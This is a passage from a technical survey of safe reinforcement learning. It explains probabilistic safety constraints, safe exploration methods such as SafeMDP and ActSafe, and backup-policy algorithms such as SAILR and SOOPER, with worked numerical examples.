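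Another remedy is to discount the reward but not the cost. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) does this for runs that never end. The best policy may then change over time, because later rewards count for less but later failures do not. The paper therefore adds the current discount weight, γ^t, to the state so that the policy can depend on it. Its algorithm needs a model of the system, which an agent in an unknown environment does not have.

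Cordiano and colleagues also show when a policy can meet a limit δ on the probability of any violation during an endless run. The probability that the first violation happens at step t must shrink fast enough that its sum over all steps stays within δ. No policy can achieve this in Curi and colleagues' example, where the state is fresh Gaussian noise at every step. Even with unbounded noise, though, the limit can be met if, for instance, the disturbances get smaller as the system settles.

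### When the agent can leave the unsafe set

An agent can continue after an unsafe step, as when a robot brushes against a wall and drives on, so a single run can include several unsafe steps. If each one has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the average number of unsafe steps per run, which can be much larger than the probability of having any.

Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, add a flag to the state so that only the first visit to an unsafe state incurs a cost. The flag x_t is 1 if the agent has not visited an unsafe state before step t, and 0 otherwise. The cost at step t is x_t if the state is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If an agent's states are safe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, the flags are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the costs are 0, 1, 0, 0. The total cost is 1 for a run with any violations and 0 for a run with none, so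 its expected value is the probability of at least one violation.

The flag has to be part of the state because the cost now depends on the past, and an MDP's cost may depend only on the current state and action. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) restores the Markov property with the same kind of flag. The flag at most doubles the number of states, which is a modest increase for an exact conversion.

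But once the flag is 0, further violations add no cost. After a spacecraft breaks the speed limit once, the constraint gives it no incentive to respect the limit for the rest of the descent. If every violation does harm, as when a delivery robot bumps into pedestrians, the designer should count every violation instead of limiting the probability of at least one.

### Charging for every unsafe step

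Paternain and colleagues use a cost that needs no flag. Consider an episode with time steps 0 to T, and let N be the number of steps at which the agent is outside the safe set. They constrain the average safety per step:

U = (1/(T + 1)) · Σ_t P(s_t is in the safe set) = 1 − E[N]/(T + 1)

Each probability in the sum is the expected value of a signal that equals 1 in a safe state and 0 in an unsafe one. U is therefore an expected total, like the return, so ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can optimise it. The agent also gets a safety signal at every step.

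It is not enough to require U ≥ 1 − δ, which for T = 99 and δ = 0.05 would allow an average of five unsafe steps per episode. Paternain and colleagues add a slack of δT/(T + 1), which raises the required average from 0.95 to 0.9995. The result is the rule for dividing δ among the steps, which is their Theorem 1:

U ≥ 1 − δ/(T + 1) implies P(s_t is in the safe set for every t from 0 to T) ≥ 1 − δ

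The condition can be written as E[N] ≤ δ, where N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode. By the union bound, the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most E[N], and therefore at most δ. In the example, the tolerance is 0.0005 per step, or 0.05 unsafe steps per episode, so the policy may average one unsafe step every 20 episodes.

Because the union bound overstates the risk when unsafe steps come in groups, the condition rejects some policies that are safe enough:

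| Behaviour over 100 steps | Probability of any violation | Expected unsafe steps | Limit of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe step in 5% of episodes | 5% | 0.05 | Passes |
| Ten unsafe steps in a row in 1% of episodes | 1% | 0.10 | Fails |
| A permanent fall, equally likely at any step, in 1% of episodes | 1% | about 0.5 | Fails |

The constraint is tightened most for permanent failures, because the agent incurs a cost at every step until the episode ends. Falls like those in the last row would have to be limited to about 0.1% of episodes, although the designer set the limit at 5%. Applying the cost only once, when the agent enters the failure state, avoids this.

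The theorem also guarantees that the stricter problem has a solution if some policy stays safe for the whole episode with probability 1 − δ/(T + 1), here 99.95%. If the safest available policy has a 1% risk, the algorithm may find no policy that satisfies the stricter constraint, even though 1% is well within the designer's limit.

With discounting, the guarantee holds only up to a time T₀ that the designer chooses. Theorem 2 then requires the discounted expected number of unsafe steps to be at most γ^(T₀)·δ, since every step up to T₀ has a weight of at least γ^(T₀). For T₀ = 300 and γ = 0.99, the limit falls from 0.05 to about 0.0025. The policy that is certain to fail at step 300 has a discounted cost of at least 0.049, so it no longer meets the limit.

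Mestres and colleagues calculate that if the designer discounts but keeps the old tolerance of δ/(T + 1) per step, the guaranteed limit on the probability of failure rises from δ to κδ, where κ is the average of 1/γ^k over the steps k = 0 to T. For 100 steps and γ = 0.99, κ is about 1.7, so a 5% limit rises to 8.6%. For 500 steps, the length of an episode in their humanoid robot experiments, the same γ would give a κ of about 30, and the limit would exceed 100% and guarantee nothing. Dividing the tolerance by κ restores the original guarantee but makes the constraint even stricter. They still discount because it worked better in their experiments, and they report that the robots were safer in practice than the theory guarantees.

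### Why an ordinary cost budget says little about the probability

Designers of constrained MDPs do not always derive the threshold from a probability. A designer might simply allow an expected 20 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Markov's inequality shows how little this says about the probability of having any. For a quantity N that is never negative, and any a > 0,

P(N ≥ a) ≤ E[N]/a

With E[N] = 20 and a = 1, the inequality gives an upper bound of 20 on the probability of at least one unsafe step, which every probability satisfies.

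A sharper inequality would not help, because policies with the same expected cost can have very different probabilities of a violation. One policy might have exactly 20 unsafe steps in every episode. Another might be safe in 98% of episodes and unsafe at all 1,000 steps in the other 2%. Both use the whole budget, but the first has a 100% probability of a violation and the second has 2%. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a cost constraint can allow violations in every run. They consider this unsuitable for autonomous driving, where even one collision is unacceptable.

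The budget does limit very bad episodes. By Markov's inequality, at least 95% of episodes have fewer than 400 unsafe steps. The same inequality guarantees at most a 5% chance of any unsafe step only if the designer cuts the budget from 20 to 0.05, which is the condition in Paternain and colleagues' Theorem 1.

A discounted threshold can be much smaller than the number of dangerous actions it permits. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) permits 0.1 dangerous actions per step and divides this rate by 1 − γ to get a discounted threshold, which is 10 when γ = 0.99. If dangerous actions are spread evenly, as the conversion assumes, a policy at this threshold takes about 100 of them in an episode of 1,000 steps.

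*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy used during learning keeps its expected cost within the threshold. Here δ controls how likely learning is to produce policies that break the limit. The limit itself still applies only to expected cost, so the small probability in the theorem does not turn the budget into a limit on failure.

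A designer can also limit the total cost of individual runs directly. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the discounted total cost to stay within a budget d with probability at least 1 − δ. If each unsafe step costs 1 and d is 0, this limits the probability of any violation. A larger d allows some violations in a run but still limits the probability of going over budget. Because the constraint depends on the whole run, the paper allows policies that depend on more than the current state.

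### Constraining the probability directly

Chen and colleagues also leave out the union bound and work with the probability that the whole run is safe. Their difficulty was in training. Policy-gradient methods, which many neural-network agents use, repeatedly adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that increases the expected return. The usual formula for that direction relies on the return being a sum over steps, which the probability of a safe run is not. Their formula for the direction that increases this probability is

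∇P(safe run) = E[ G · Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) ]

G is 1 if every state in the run was safe and 0 otherwise, and ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the change in parameters that makes the action taken at step t more likely. After a safe run, the update makes every action the agent took a little more likely, but a run with any violation produces no update from this term. An improved version replaces the part of G that depends on future states with an estimate of the probability of staying safe from that point on. A run that becomes unsafe at step 80 then still provides information about the earlier actions.

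The advantage over the per-step condition is a higher possible return. Let R be the best return under the direct constraint and R′ the best return under Paternain and colleagues' stricter one. Chen and colleagues prove that

R′ ≤ R ≤ R′ + λδT/(T + 1)

The best return under the direct constraint, R, cannot be lower than the best return under the stricter one, R′, because every policy that meets the stricter constraint also meets the direct one. The Lagrange multiplier of the stricter problem, λ, is the rate at which the best return rises as that constraint is loosened slightly. For T = 99 and δ = 0.05, using the direct constraint can raise the return by at most 0.0495λ. This gain is small when the safety requirement is easy to meet, because λ is then small, and it disappears at δ = 0, where both constraints forbid every violation. The proof assumes that the agent can represent any policy,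 which a neural network can do only approximately.

In experiments on a simulated lunar lander, the craft had to stay below a speed limit for the whole episode with 95% probability. Without a constraint, it did so in 84.3% of test episodes. Training with the per-step constraint raised this to 89.0%, the direct method to 93.3%, and the improved direct method to 95.3%, with a return close to that of the unconstrained agent. Any policy that met the per-step condition for δ = 0.05 would have been at least 95% safe, so training presumably did not find one. The gap between 89.0% and 95.3% is therefore partly due to how well the methods train. In a simulated car task, the direct method achieved 99.1% safety and a return of 14.6, compared with 89.4% and 7.9 for the per-step constraint, but the two agents also used different learning algorithms.

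In *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Paternain (2024) report that when runs are long, the direct method's gradient estimates vary so much from one run to the next that learning can be slow or fail. They propose a compromise in which the agent earns a safety bonus at a step only if all of the last N + 1 steps were safe. Setting N = 0 gives the per-step version, and N = T gives the direct one.

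Intermediate values of N do not always give a less strict guarantee. With N = 9, a single unsafe step in the middle of an episode makes ten overlapping windows unsafe, so the theoretical condition counts it ten times, while the per-step condition counts it once. The algorithm avoids this by adjusting the multiplier according to whether whole episodes were safe and using the windows only for the training signal. In simulated driving and rolling tasks, it achieved a better trade-off between return and safety than either extreme.

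In 2026, Mestres and colleagues extended the gradient formula to any constraint that depends on the whole run, including the direct constraint. In their experiments, however, the direct constraint tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too rare. They trained their humanoid robot and drone with a smoothed per-step cost instead. The direct constraint permits the better policy, but the stricter per-step cost can be easier to learn from.

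Even a perfect solution to the direct problem can fail on purpose to reduce cost, as long as it stays within the tolerated risk. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions. One has zero cost and always fails, and the other has a cost of 1 and succeeds half the time. If the required probability of success is 25%, the policy with the lowest cost chooses each action half the time, so it fails deliberately in half its runs. In the paper's simulation of a delivery robot that had to succeed with probability 60%, the standard solution also gave up on some deliveries to save energy.

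The remedy is to count the running costs of safe runs only, on the grounds that the battery power a crashed drone has saved doesn't matter. In the example with two actions, always choosing the one that can succeed is then as good as tossing the coin, and it doubles the probability of success to 50%. In the delivery simulation, the average cost of a successful run fell from 21.8 to 19.7. The drawback is that unsafe runs may have high running costs, since those costs no longer count.

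## How can an agent explore without losing the way back?

A designer has to know which states to penalize before turning a limit on probability into a cost. In unknown terrain, nobody can list the traps in advance, so an agent that must be able to return home has to use an uncertain map to estimate how likely it is to get back from each place it might go. Moldovan and Abbeel built their 2012 algorithm around this estimate.

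### Why the exact calculation is too hard

Their proof of NP-hardness shows that a fast way to decide whether a policy is δ-safe would also solve 3SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3SAT puzzle is a formula such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)

usually with many more brackets. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the letters makes every bracket true.

Moldovan and Abbeel encode the formula as an agent's road home. The agent leaves its home state, D, for a state S and waits there until it is recalled. The road back from S to D has one checkpoint per bracket, and each checkpoint has three gates, one for each term in the bracket. A gate is open if its term is true. The agent doesn't know which letters are true and considers all combinations equally likely. The road is open in some possible environment exactly when some combination makes the whole formula true. Deciding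 whether the agent's chance of returning is above zero therefore also decides whether the formula can be made true.

The difficulty comes from gates that share a letter and so open and close together. If every gate opened independently, the agent could multiply the probabilities along the road. But a safe explorer needs these correlations, because without them it could never learn from looking at one place that another, unvisited square is safe.

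The construction is rather special because it concerns an agent that leaves home (one that stays at D is safe whatever the formula) and uses a very low safety level. With 20 letters and a single working combination, the chance of getting home is about one in a million. Still, the construction rules out an efficient exact method that works for every belief, unless 3SAT can also be solved efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore look for a condition that is stricter than δ-safety and easier to compute.

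### One average map, with a correction

They replace the agent's many possible environments with a single one, whose transition probabilities p are the averages under its belief. On its own this is unsafe, as the locked door showed earlier, so they subtract a correction wherever the agent is uncertain what an action will do:

σ(s, a) = Σ_s′ E_β[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ]

For each possible next state s′, the formula takes the environments in which s′ is less likely than average and averages the shortfall over the belief. σ is 0 if the agent is certain about an action and negative otherwise. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that adding σ to the reward at every step in the average environment gives a total no higher than the true average over the belief. The proof requires the true expected total to lie between 0 and 1 in every environment, which a probability always does.

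One of the test maps described earlier has a move after which the agent can return only over an unseen square, which is passable with probability 0.8. In the average environment, each attempt to cross the square succeeds with that probability and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, free to try again. The estimated chance of getting back, v, is then

v = 0.8 + 0.2v, so v = 1

and the trap has disappeared. To compute the correction, consider the two possible results of an attempt:

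- Getting through has an average probability of 0.8. In a fifth of the environments the probability is 0, which is 0.8 too low, so this contributes −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16.
- Staying put has an average probability of 0.2. In four fifths of the environments the probability is 0, so this contributes −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16.

The correction is therefore −0.32 per attempt, and

v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v, so v = 0.6

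The method puts the chance of failure at 0.4 when it is really 0.2, so it errs on the safe side. On this map, Moldovan and Abbeel's agent refused the move at a safety level of 1 and made it at levels of 0.6 or below. A designer who would accept a safety level of 0.8 therefore has to set the level to 0.6 before the agent will make the move.

The factor of two arises because the bound uses the worst case for where each transition leads. An exact correction would multiply each difference P − p by the agent's chance of getting home from s′ in that environment. The bound sets this chance to 1 when the difference is negative and to 0 when it is positive. In the example, getting through always leads home, so under the exact correction the positive and negative differences for that result would cancel, leaving only the −0.16 for staying put. Solving v = 0.8 − 0.16 + 0.2v then gives exactly 0.8.

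If the way back is open with probability q, the same calculation gives an estimate of 2q − 1. For a door that is locked with probability one half, the estimate is 0, so the method treats the room as if it were certain to trap the agent. The method is most useful when the agent is already fairly sure of its way back.

### Planning the return first

With the correction in place, Moldovan and Abbeel need two planning problems for each move. The agent does the following:

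1. It updates its belief with its latest observations and computes the average environment, the correction σ and the exploration bonus.
2. It solves an ordinary MDP for the best way home. Reaching home earns 1 and ends the run, and every other step earns σ. The solution is a return policy and, for each state s, a lower bound v(s) on the probability of getting home from there.
3. It solves a constrained MDP for the exploration policy, with reward plus bonus as the objective and the safety requirement as the constraint.
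4. It takes one action and starts again, until no bonus remains to collect.

The constraint in the third step is

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( (1 − γ)·v(S_t) + γ·σ(S_t, A_t) ) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where the expectation is taken in the average environment. The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, and when it does, the agent gets home with probability at least v. The σ term corrects for uncertainty on the outbound trip in the same way as on the return. Since the left-hand side is an expected discounted total, the agent can solve the problem with the linear program for constrained MDPs.

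The agent can plan its return separately from its exploration because the return policy affects the exploration problem only through v, and a higher v only makes the constraint easier to meet. The best return policy is therefore the same whatever the agent decides to explore.

The best policy in a constrained MDP often has to randomise, and in Moldovan and Abbeel's experiments this sometimes sent the agent on random walks. They therefore changed the agent so that when the solution mixes several actions, it takes the safest of them.

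The algorithm also resets "home" to the agent's current state each time it plans. Each plan therefore limits the risk of being unable to return to where that plan began, but the proof does not limit the total risk over a long run. The agent carries out only the first action of each plan, which normally keeps the real risk per plan below the limit. Even small risks add up, however, as Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter warn in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020).

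### Why the constraint improved exploration on Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel first tried the method on simple grids like the one with the unseen square. The agent sees the heights of the squares around it and can drop any distance, even where it can't climb back. On one map, the safe explorer rejected a move because it had found no way back. After seeing more of the map, it found a return path and made the move. An explorer with the same bonus but no constraint got stuck on its third move. On randomly generated maps of up to 40 by 40 squares, the agent uncovered a larger share of the map with the constraint than without it.

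The Mars simulation uses squares of 20 metres. The rover starts with height data from orbit, accurate to about a quarter of a metre, and takes better measurements as it drives, most precisely at close range. Moldovan and Abbeel ran it for 15,000 steps on the 2 km by 1 km site and measured how far the entropy of the height map, a measure of its overall uncertainty, had fallen:

| Required probability of getting back | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
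|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

Even under the strictest of these constraints, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did without one. The unconstrained rover got stuck in a crater, where it had little left to observe. A constrained rover skipped some informative squares early on but could still reach the others.

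Among the constrained runs, the rover learned more at lower safety levels, almost five times as much at 0.70 as at 0.98. This is possibly in part because the correction overstates the danger, so a strict safety level forbids many safe moves. A level of 1 was impossible on this terrain. The paper gives only one figure for each level, from one site, so it doesn't show how often a rover at 0.70 would have been trapped.

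The planning times matter little for a rover that needs about a quarter of an hour to drive 20 metres. They would be far too long for a drone, and they apply to a grid of only 50 by 100 squares. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* argues that solving a large linear program at every step is demanding even for small problems.

Roderick and colleagues point to a different limitation of the 2012 method, which assumes that the agent already knows how observable features determine what its actions do. The rover knows that a climb of more than 5 degrees will fail and only has to learn the heights. A rover that didn't know how its wheels behave in sand would need a different method.

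### Growing a set of safe states

The algorithm in the 2016 paper, SafeMDP, does not average over environments. It assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but not which states are safe. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must be at least a threshold h, and the agent can take noisy measurements of this value in the states it visits. The agent models r with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that uses the measurements so far to estimate the safety value of every state, with a margin of error.

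From these the agent computes a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound u(s) on the safety value. It also knows a constant L, the most that the value can change per unit of distance. A new state s counts as safe if some state s′ already in the set satisfies

l(s′) − L · distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose the delivery robot needs a grip of at least 2 to avoid slipping, and grip can't change by more than 1 per metre. If the grip beside a lamp post is at least 5, everywhere within 3 metres of the post is safe.

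Before the robot may enter a safe state, it must also be able to reach that state in one step from the current set and return to the set through safe states only. If part of the pavement near the lamp post lies below a kerb that the robot can't climb, that area stays out of bounds, even if the robot would have good grip there, until it finds a safe way back up.

Within the permitted set, the agent looks for places where a favourable measurement would prove a new state safe. It goes to the most uncertain of these by the shortest safe path, takes a measurement and recomputes the permitted set. It stops when the uncertainty at all such places is below a tolerance ε.

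The 2016 paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − α, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds everything it can safely reach, to within ε. Unlike the 2012 guarantee, this one covers the whole run. The paper writes δ for α, but α is a confidence error, not a tolerated risk. Because the moves are deterministic, the guarantee can fail only if the Gaussian process's margins of error are too small.

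The theorem requires very wide margins. With α = 0.05, they are at least 360 standard deviations after 100 measurements, even if one slowly growing term in the formula is only 1. In the experiments, the researchers used a fixed margin of about 1.4 standard deviations, which covers the true value 84% of the time for a bell curve. They say this margin aims at safety in each round, not over all rounds together, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to the experiments. They also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration.

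The test took place on a simulated area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, at the same coordinates as the 2012 site, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time:

- Without the check for a way back, the rover soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target.
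- With that check but no safety threshold, it crossed the rim of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. According to its model of movement, which treats Mars as flat, it could return from anywhere.
- Without the preference for measurements that could enlarge the set, it stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

These results are not comparable with those from 2012, because here the rover can climb slopes of 30 degrees instead of 5.

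SafeMDP requires prior knowledge of the exact effect of every action, a limit on how fast safety can change, and a safe seed, which is an initial set of states that the agent knows to be safe and can move around in. The agent also can't reach a safe region surrounded by unsafe ground, although a designer with a full map might have moved it there.

Plaut and colleagues do without the seed by letting the agent ask a mentor whenever its situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that the rate at which it asks falls towards zero over time. Their method still relies on the assumption that what the agent learns in one state applies to similar ones, much as SafeMDP relies on the assumption that safety changes gradually.

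Roderick and colleagues also start the agent from a set of states and actions known to be safe, but they don't assume it knows what its other actions do, and they allow chance to affect the results. Instead, they give the agent a table of analogies that limits how much the effects of two actions can differ. For example, it can practise on a tightrope a few feet off the ground and apply what it learns to one between two tall buildings. With high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs, because it stays within a set of states and actions that no chance event can take it out of. No such set exists in an environment where every action has some small risk of disaster.

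### From safe states to safe policies

Methods that list states work well on a grid, but a robot arm or a car has a continuous range of positions and speeds, and its designers may not know exactly how it responds to commands. ActSafe, introduced in *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024), therefore expands a set of safe policies rather than listing states. The agent knows the cost function but has to learn the dynamics, or how its actions change its state, and it must keep the expected cost of every policy it uses within a threshold d.

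The agent starts with at least one policy that it knows to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or from human demonstrations. From its data, it works out which models of the dynamics are still plausible, and it judges each policy by its expected cost under the worst of them. A new policy π joins the set if some policy π′ already in it satisfies

worst-case cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d

D is a limit on how much the two policies' costs can differ, based on how differently they act. It has the same role as L times distance in SafeMDP. Suppose the threshold is 1, the known policy has a worst-case cost of 0.6, and D is 0.5 for a more ambitious policy. The total is 1.1, which is over the threshold, so the agent cannot try the new policy. If more data on the known policy brings its worst-case cost down to 0.4, the total falls to 0.9 and the agent can try the new policy.

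The agent can therefore enlarge the set of policies it knows to be safe without leaving that set, by learning more about the policies already in it. In the first phase of training, it ignores the task reward and runs whichever safe policy it expects to pass through the most uncertain situations. It pursues the reward later, because an agent that did so from the start might never gather the data needed to show that the best policy is safe.

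As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the threshold and the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by expanding the set. The proof assumes smooth dynamics and Gaussian noise of a known size. Its bound on the number of episodes grows with at least the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the bound by at least 64.

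With Gaussian process models, ActSafe incurred no cost while learning two classic control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole mounted on a cart. A version that used the average model instead of the worst plausible one did incur costs. Similarly, Moldovan and Abbeel's constraint based on the average environment failed in their Mars experiment. ActSafe's caution also left it with a lower final reward than the unsafe versions.

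For robots that navigate by camera, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. Newly initialised networks cannot yet predict danger, so the agent did not have to be safe for the first 200,000 of 5 million training steps. After that, it broke the cost limit much less often than competing methods but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. On three harder tasks with rare rewards, it did much better than a greedy agent and exceeded the cost limit once.

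These experiments show that the idea of expanding a safe set can be useful for policies with 750,000 parameters, whereas earlier methods with similar guarantees could handle only a few. The guarantee doesn't extend to such large policies, because the researchers tuned the weight on uncertainty instead of deriving it from the theory. The limit was also on expected cost, set at 25 per 1,000-step episode, which is a poor guide to the probability of any single accident. Wendl and colleagues add that an agent that ignores reward while exploring may do its task badly in the meantime. Their own method relies on a backup policy instead.

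### Keeping a way back without resets

ActSafe does not require the agent to return to where it started. Each episode ends with a reset to a starting state. In practice, this means somebody carries the robot back, which is impossible for a rover on Mars.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) restores the requirement of a way back for an agent that must learn its dynamics in one continuous run. The agent starts in a region where it knows how to stay safe. Every plan must satisfy the constraints and end in this region under every model consistent with the agent's data. Under at least one of those models, the plan must also pass through a situation the agent is uncertain about.

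Because its model is imperfect, the agent may never reach the situation it was aiming for, but it learns something either way. If it arrives, it gets the measurement it wanted, and if it ends up far from where the model predicted, it finds out that the model was wrong somewhere along the way. Once it has new data, it plans again from wherever it is. It always has a route back to the safe region but seldom has to take it, which saves the time it would spend on repeated returns.

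Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the agent satisfies its constraints at every time step and becomes nearly optimal over a fixed planning horizon in finite time. In simulated car racing and drone flight, the agent accumulated about a tenth as much tracking error as one that, like ActSafe, explored first and pursued the task afterwards. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds.

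The guarantee covers all time steps because the proof assumes that random disturbances never exceed a known size. The agent must also be able to steer between any two points in its safe region, whichever plausible model is true. Like SafeMDP, it can't discover safe behaviour that it can reach only through unsafe behaviour.

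## How can the limit be kept while the agent is still learning?

A learning agent changes its policy after almost every episode, and nobody knows in advance exactly how the new policy will behave. If the dynamics are unknown, there are two main ways to keep the limit during learning. A trusted backup policy can take over when the learner proposes something too risky, or the learner can choose only policies that meet the limit even on a pessimistic estimate of their cost.

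### Comparing each action with the backup

Wagener and colleagues took the first approach in 2021 with an algorithm called SAILR. It needs a backup policy, μ, which might simply brake until the robot stops. It also needs an estimate, Q(s, a), of the probability that the agent will fail if it takes action a in state s and follows the backup from then on. Q(s, μ) is the same probability if the backup chooses the first action too. Whenever the learner proposes an action, SAILR computes how much risk the action would add:

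A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ)

A difference of this kind is known as an advantage. If it is greater than a threshold η, the backup chooses the action instead.

Suppose the delivery robot's backup is to take the long route, which has a 1% risk. If the learner proposes the short route, the added risk is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. If the threshold is below 0.09, the backup takes over and the robot goes the long way.

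SAILR lets the learner act as long as its action is not much worse than the backup's, so the learner can still try to recover when it is already in danger. A rule that blocked every action with Q(s, a) above a fixed limit would work badly in that situation. If the robot is skidding and the backup would fail 90% of the time, every action might exceed a limit of 5%, and the rule would then hand control to the backup. Because SAILR compares each action with the backup's, the backup has to be safe from the start of an episode but not from every state the agent might reach, and it doesn't have to earn any reward.

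### How small added risks build up

The threshold applies at every step, so the added risks accumulate. Wagener and colleagues' Theorem 2 limits the total for the learner and backup together, whatever the learner proposes:

probability of failure ≤ Q(start, μ) + (η + σ)/(1 − γ)

The probability is the discounted one from their chance constraint. The term σ allows for errors in the risk estimate and is 0 if the estimate is exact. The rest follows because the action at step t adds at most η to the risk, weighted by γ^t, and these weights add up to 1/(1 − γ).

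With γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100. If the backup has a risk of 0.01 and the estimate is exact, a threshold of 0.001 guarantees only

0.01 + 100 × 0.001 = 0.11

To guarantee a limit of 0.05, the designer needs a threshold of (0.05 − 0.01)/100 = 0.0004. This calculation covers the worst case, in which the learner uses its whole allowance at every step. With a threshold of 0, the combined policy is at least as safe as the backup.

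Errors in the risk estimate accumulate in the same way. If the estimate can be wrong by up to e in any state, σ can be as large as (1 + γ)e, or about 2e. With e = 0.001, the guaranteed limit rises by about 0.2. Even with a threshold of 0, an error of 0.0002 uses up the whole margin between 0.01 and 0.05. Measuring a 1% risk by trial and error with a standard error of 0.0002 would take about 250,000 runs of the backup from a single state.

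A designer who has a model can reduce σ by planning ahead, but planning k steps ahead only multiplies σ by γ^k, so halving it takes 69 steps when γ = 0.99. An estimate that consistently overstates the risk can have σ = 0, but causes more takeovers.

### Learning to do without the backup

The backup may not be available after training, for example because it needs a lot of computation. SAILR therefore also trains the learner to avoid takeovers. The learner trains on a modified problem in which a takeover ends the episode with a reward of −1. In the real environment, the backup keeps the agent safe after a takeover, but the learner's training data stop at the action that triggered it. The modified problem has no constraint, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

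In principle, this penalty works at any size, unlike the usual penalty for cost. The least risky action in a state is never riskier than the backup's choice, so at least one action always passes the test. Rewards are never negative, so an optimal learner always does better by choosing such an action than by triggering a takeover.

In practice, the learner is only approximately optimal. Theorem 1 covers a policy whose return in the modified problem is within ε of the best possible. If this policy runs without the backup, its probability of failure is at most the limit from Theorem 2 plus ε. Keeping ε small enough is demanding, because it is an amount of return but adds directly to a probability. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, returns can reach 100, and the learner must be within 0.01 of the optimum to add no more than one percentage point of risk. A larger penalty reduces the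 added risk, which is ε divided by the size of the penalty.

The same theorem limits how much return the agent gives up. Let p be the (discounted) probability that the best policy would trigger a takeover. The learned policy's return is then at most

2p/(1 − γ) + ε

below the best policy's. With γ = 0.99, this is 200p + ε. If the backup would override the best policy in 5% of runs, the loss could be up to 10 out of a maximum of 100. At 50%, the limit on the loss reaches 100 and guarantees nothing.

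The delivery robot shows how such a loss can arise. With δ = 0.05, its best policy takes the short route in 4/9 of its trips and has an expected return of 6.67. SAILR can't reproduce this policy because it evaluates one action at a time and can't allow the short route only some of the time. With a threshold below 0.09, it always overrides the short route, and the robot gets the long route's return of 4. With a higher threshold, the robot may take the short route every time, at a risk of 10%.

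Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. One earned reward for driving fast around a circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle, and its backup was to brake. All three versions of SAILR had fewer violations in training than three constrained methods, and were safer and earned higher return afterwards. The other robot, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations in training than the other methods on this task, and its return was similar to that of the constrained method CPO. In both tasks, the risk estimate used a cost that rose as the robot approached the unsafe set, which made the backup intervene earlier than the theory requires.

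On the half-cheetah, one version used a simple rule based on the predicted height after the next action. It had no violations during training, but its learned policy was consistently unsafe without the backup, probably because the rule rejected every action in some states and so left the learner no acceptable choice to learn there. Versions that planned several steps ahead stayed safe after training.

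### Keeping a running total of cost

The loss limit for SAILR depends on the probability that the backup would override the best policy. Wendl and colleagues object that the theory does not ensure this probability shrinks as the agent learns. They designed their algorithm, SOOPER (January 2026), to make it shrink.

SOOPER also has a trusted policy, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data. It keeps a running total of the cost in the current episode, instead of testing the risk added by each action. At each step, it adds this total to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost of taking the proposed action and then following the trusted policy. If the sum is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the trusted policy takes over.

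Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 25 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 15. If the trusted policy would incur at most 8 more after an action, the total would be at most 23, so the agent may take that action. If the trusted policy would incur 12 more, the total would be 27, so the trusted policy takes over instead.

The pessimistic estimate comes from an average model of the dynamics, with an extra cost wherever the model is uncertain. Moldovan and Abbeel use the same principle to correct for their average map. As the agent collects data, the extra cost shrinks and the trusted policy takes over less often.

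SOOPER's training problem also ends at a takeover, but the final reward is a cautious estimate of the return the trusted policy would earn from there, so the learner avoids a takeover only when it expects to do better itself. The learner also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain situations, so it explores while working on the task, whereas ActSafe starts with a phase that ignores the task.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, the expected cost is within the budget in every episode and the average regret per episode goes to zero. This guarantee covers the learner and the trusted policy together, whereas SAILR's Theorem 1 also covers the learner alone. SOOPER also requires more of the trusted policy, whose expected future cost must be no higher than the best policy's in every state, not only at the start.

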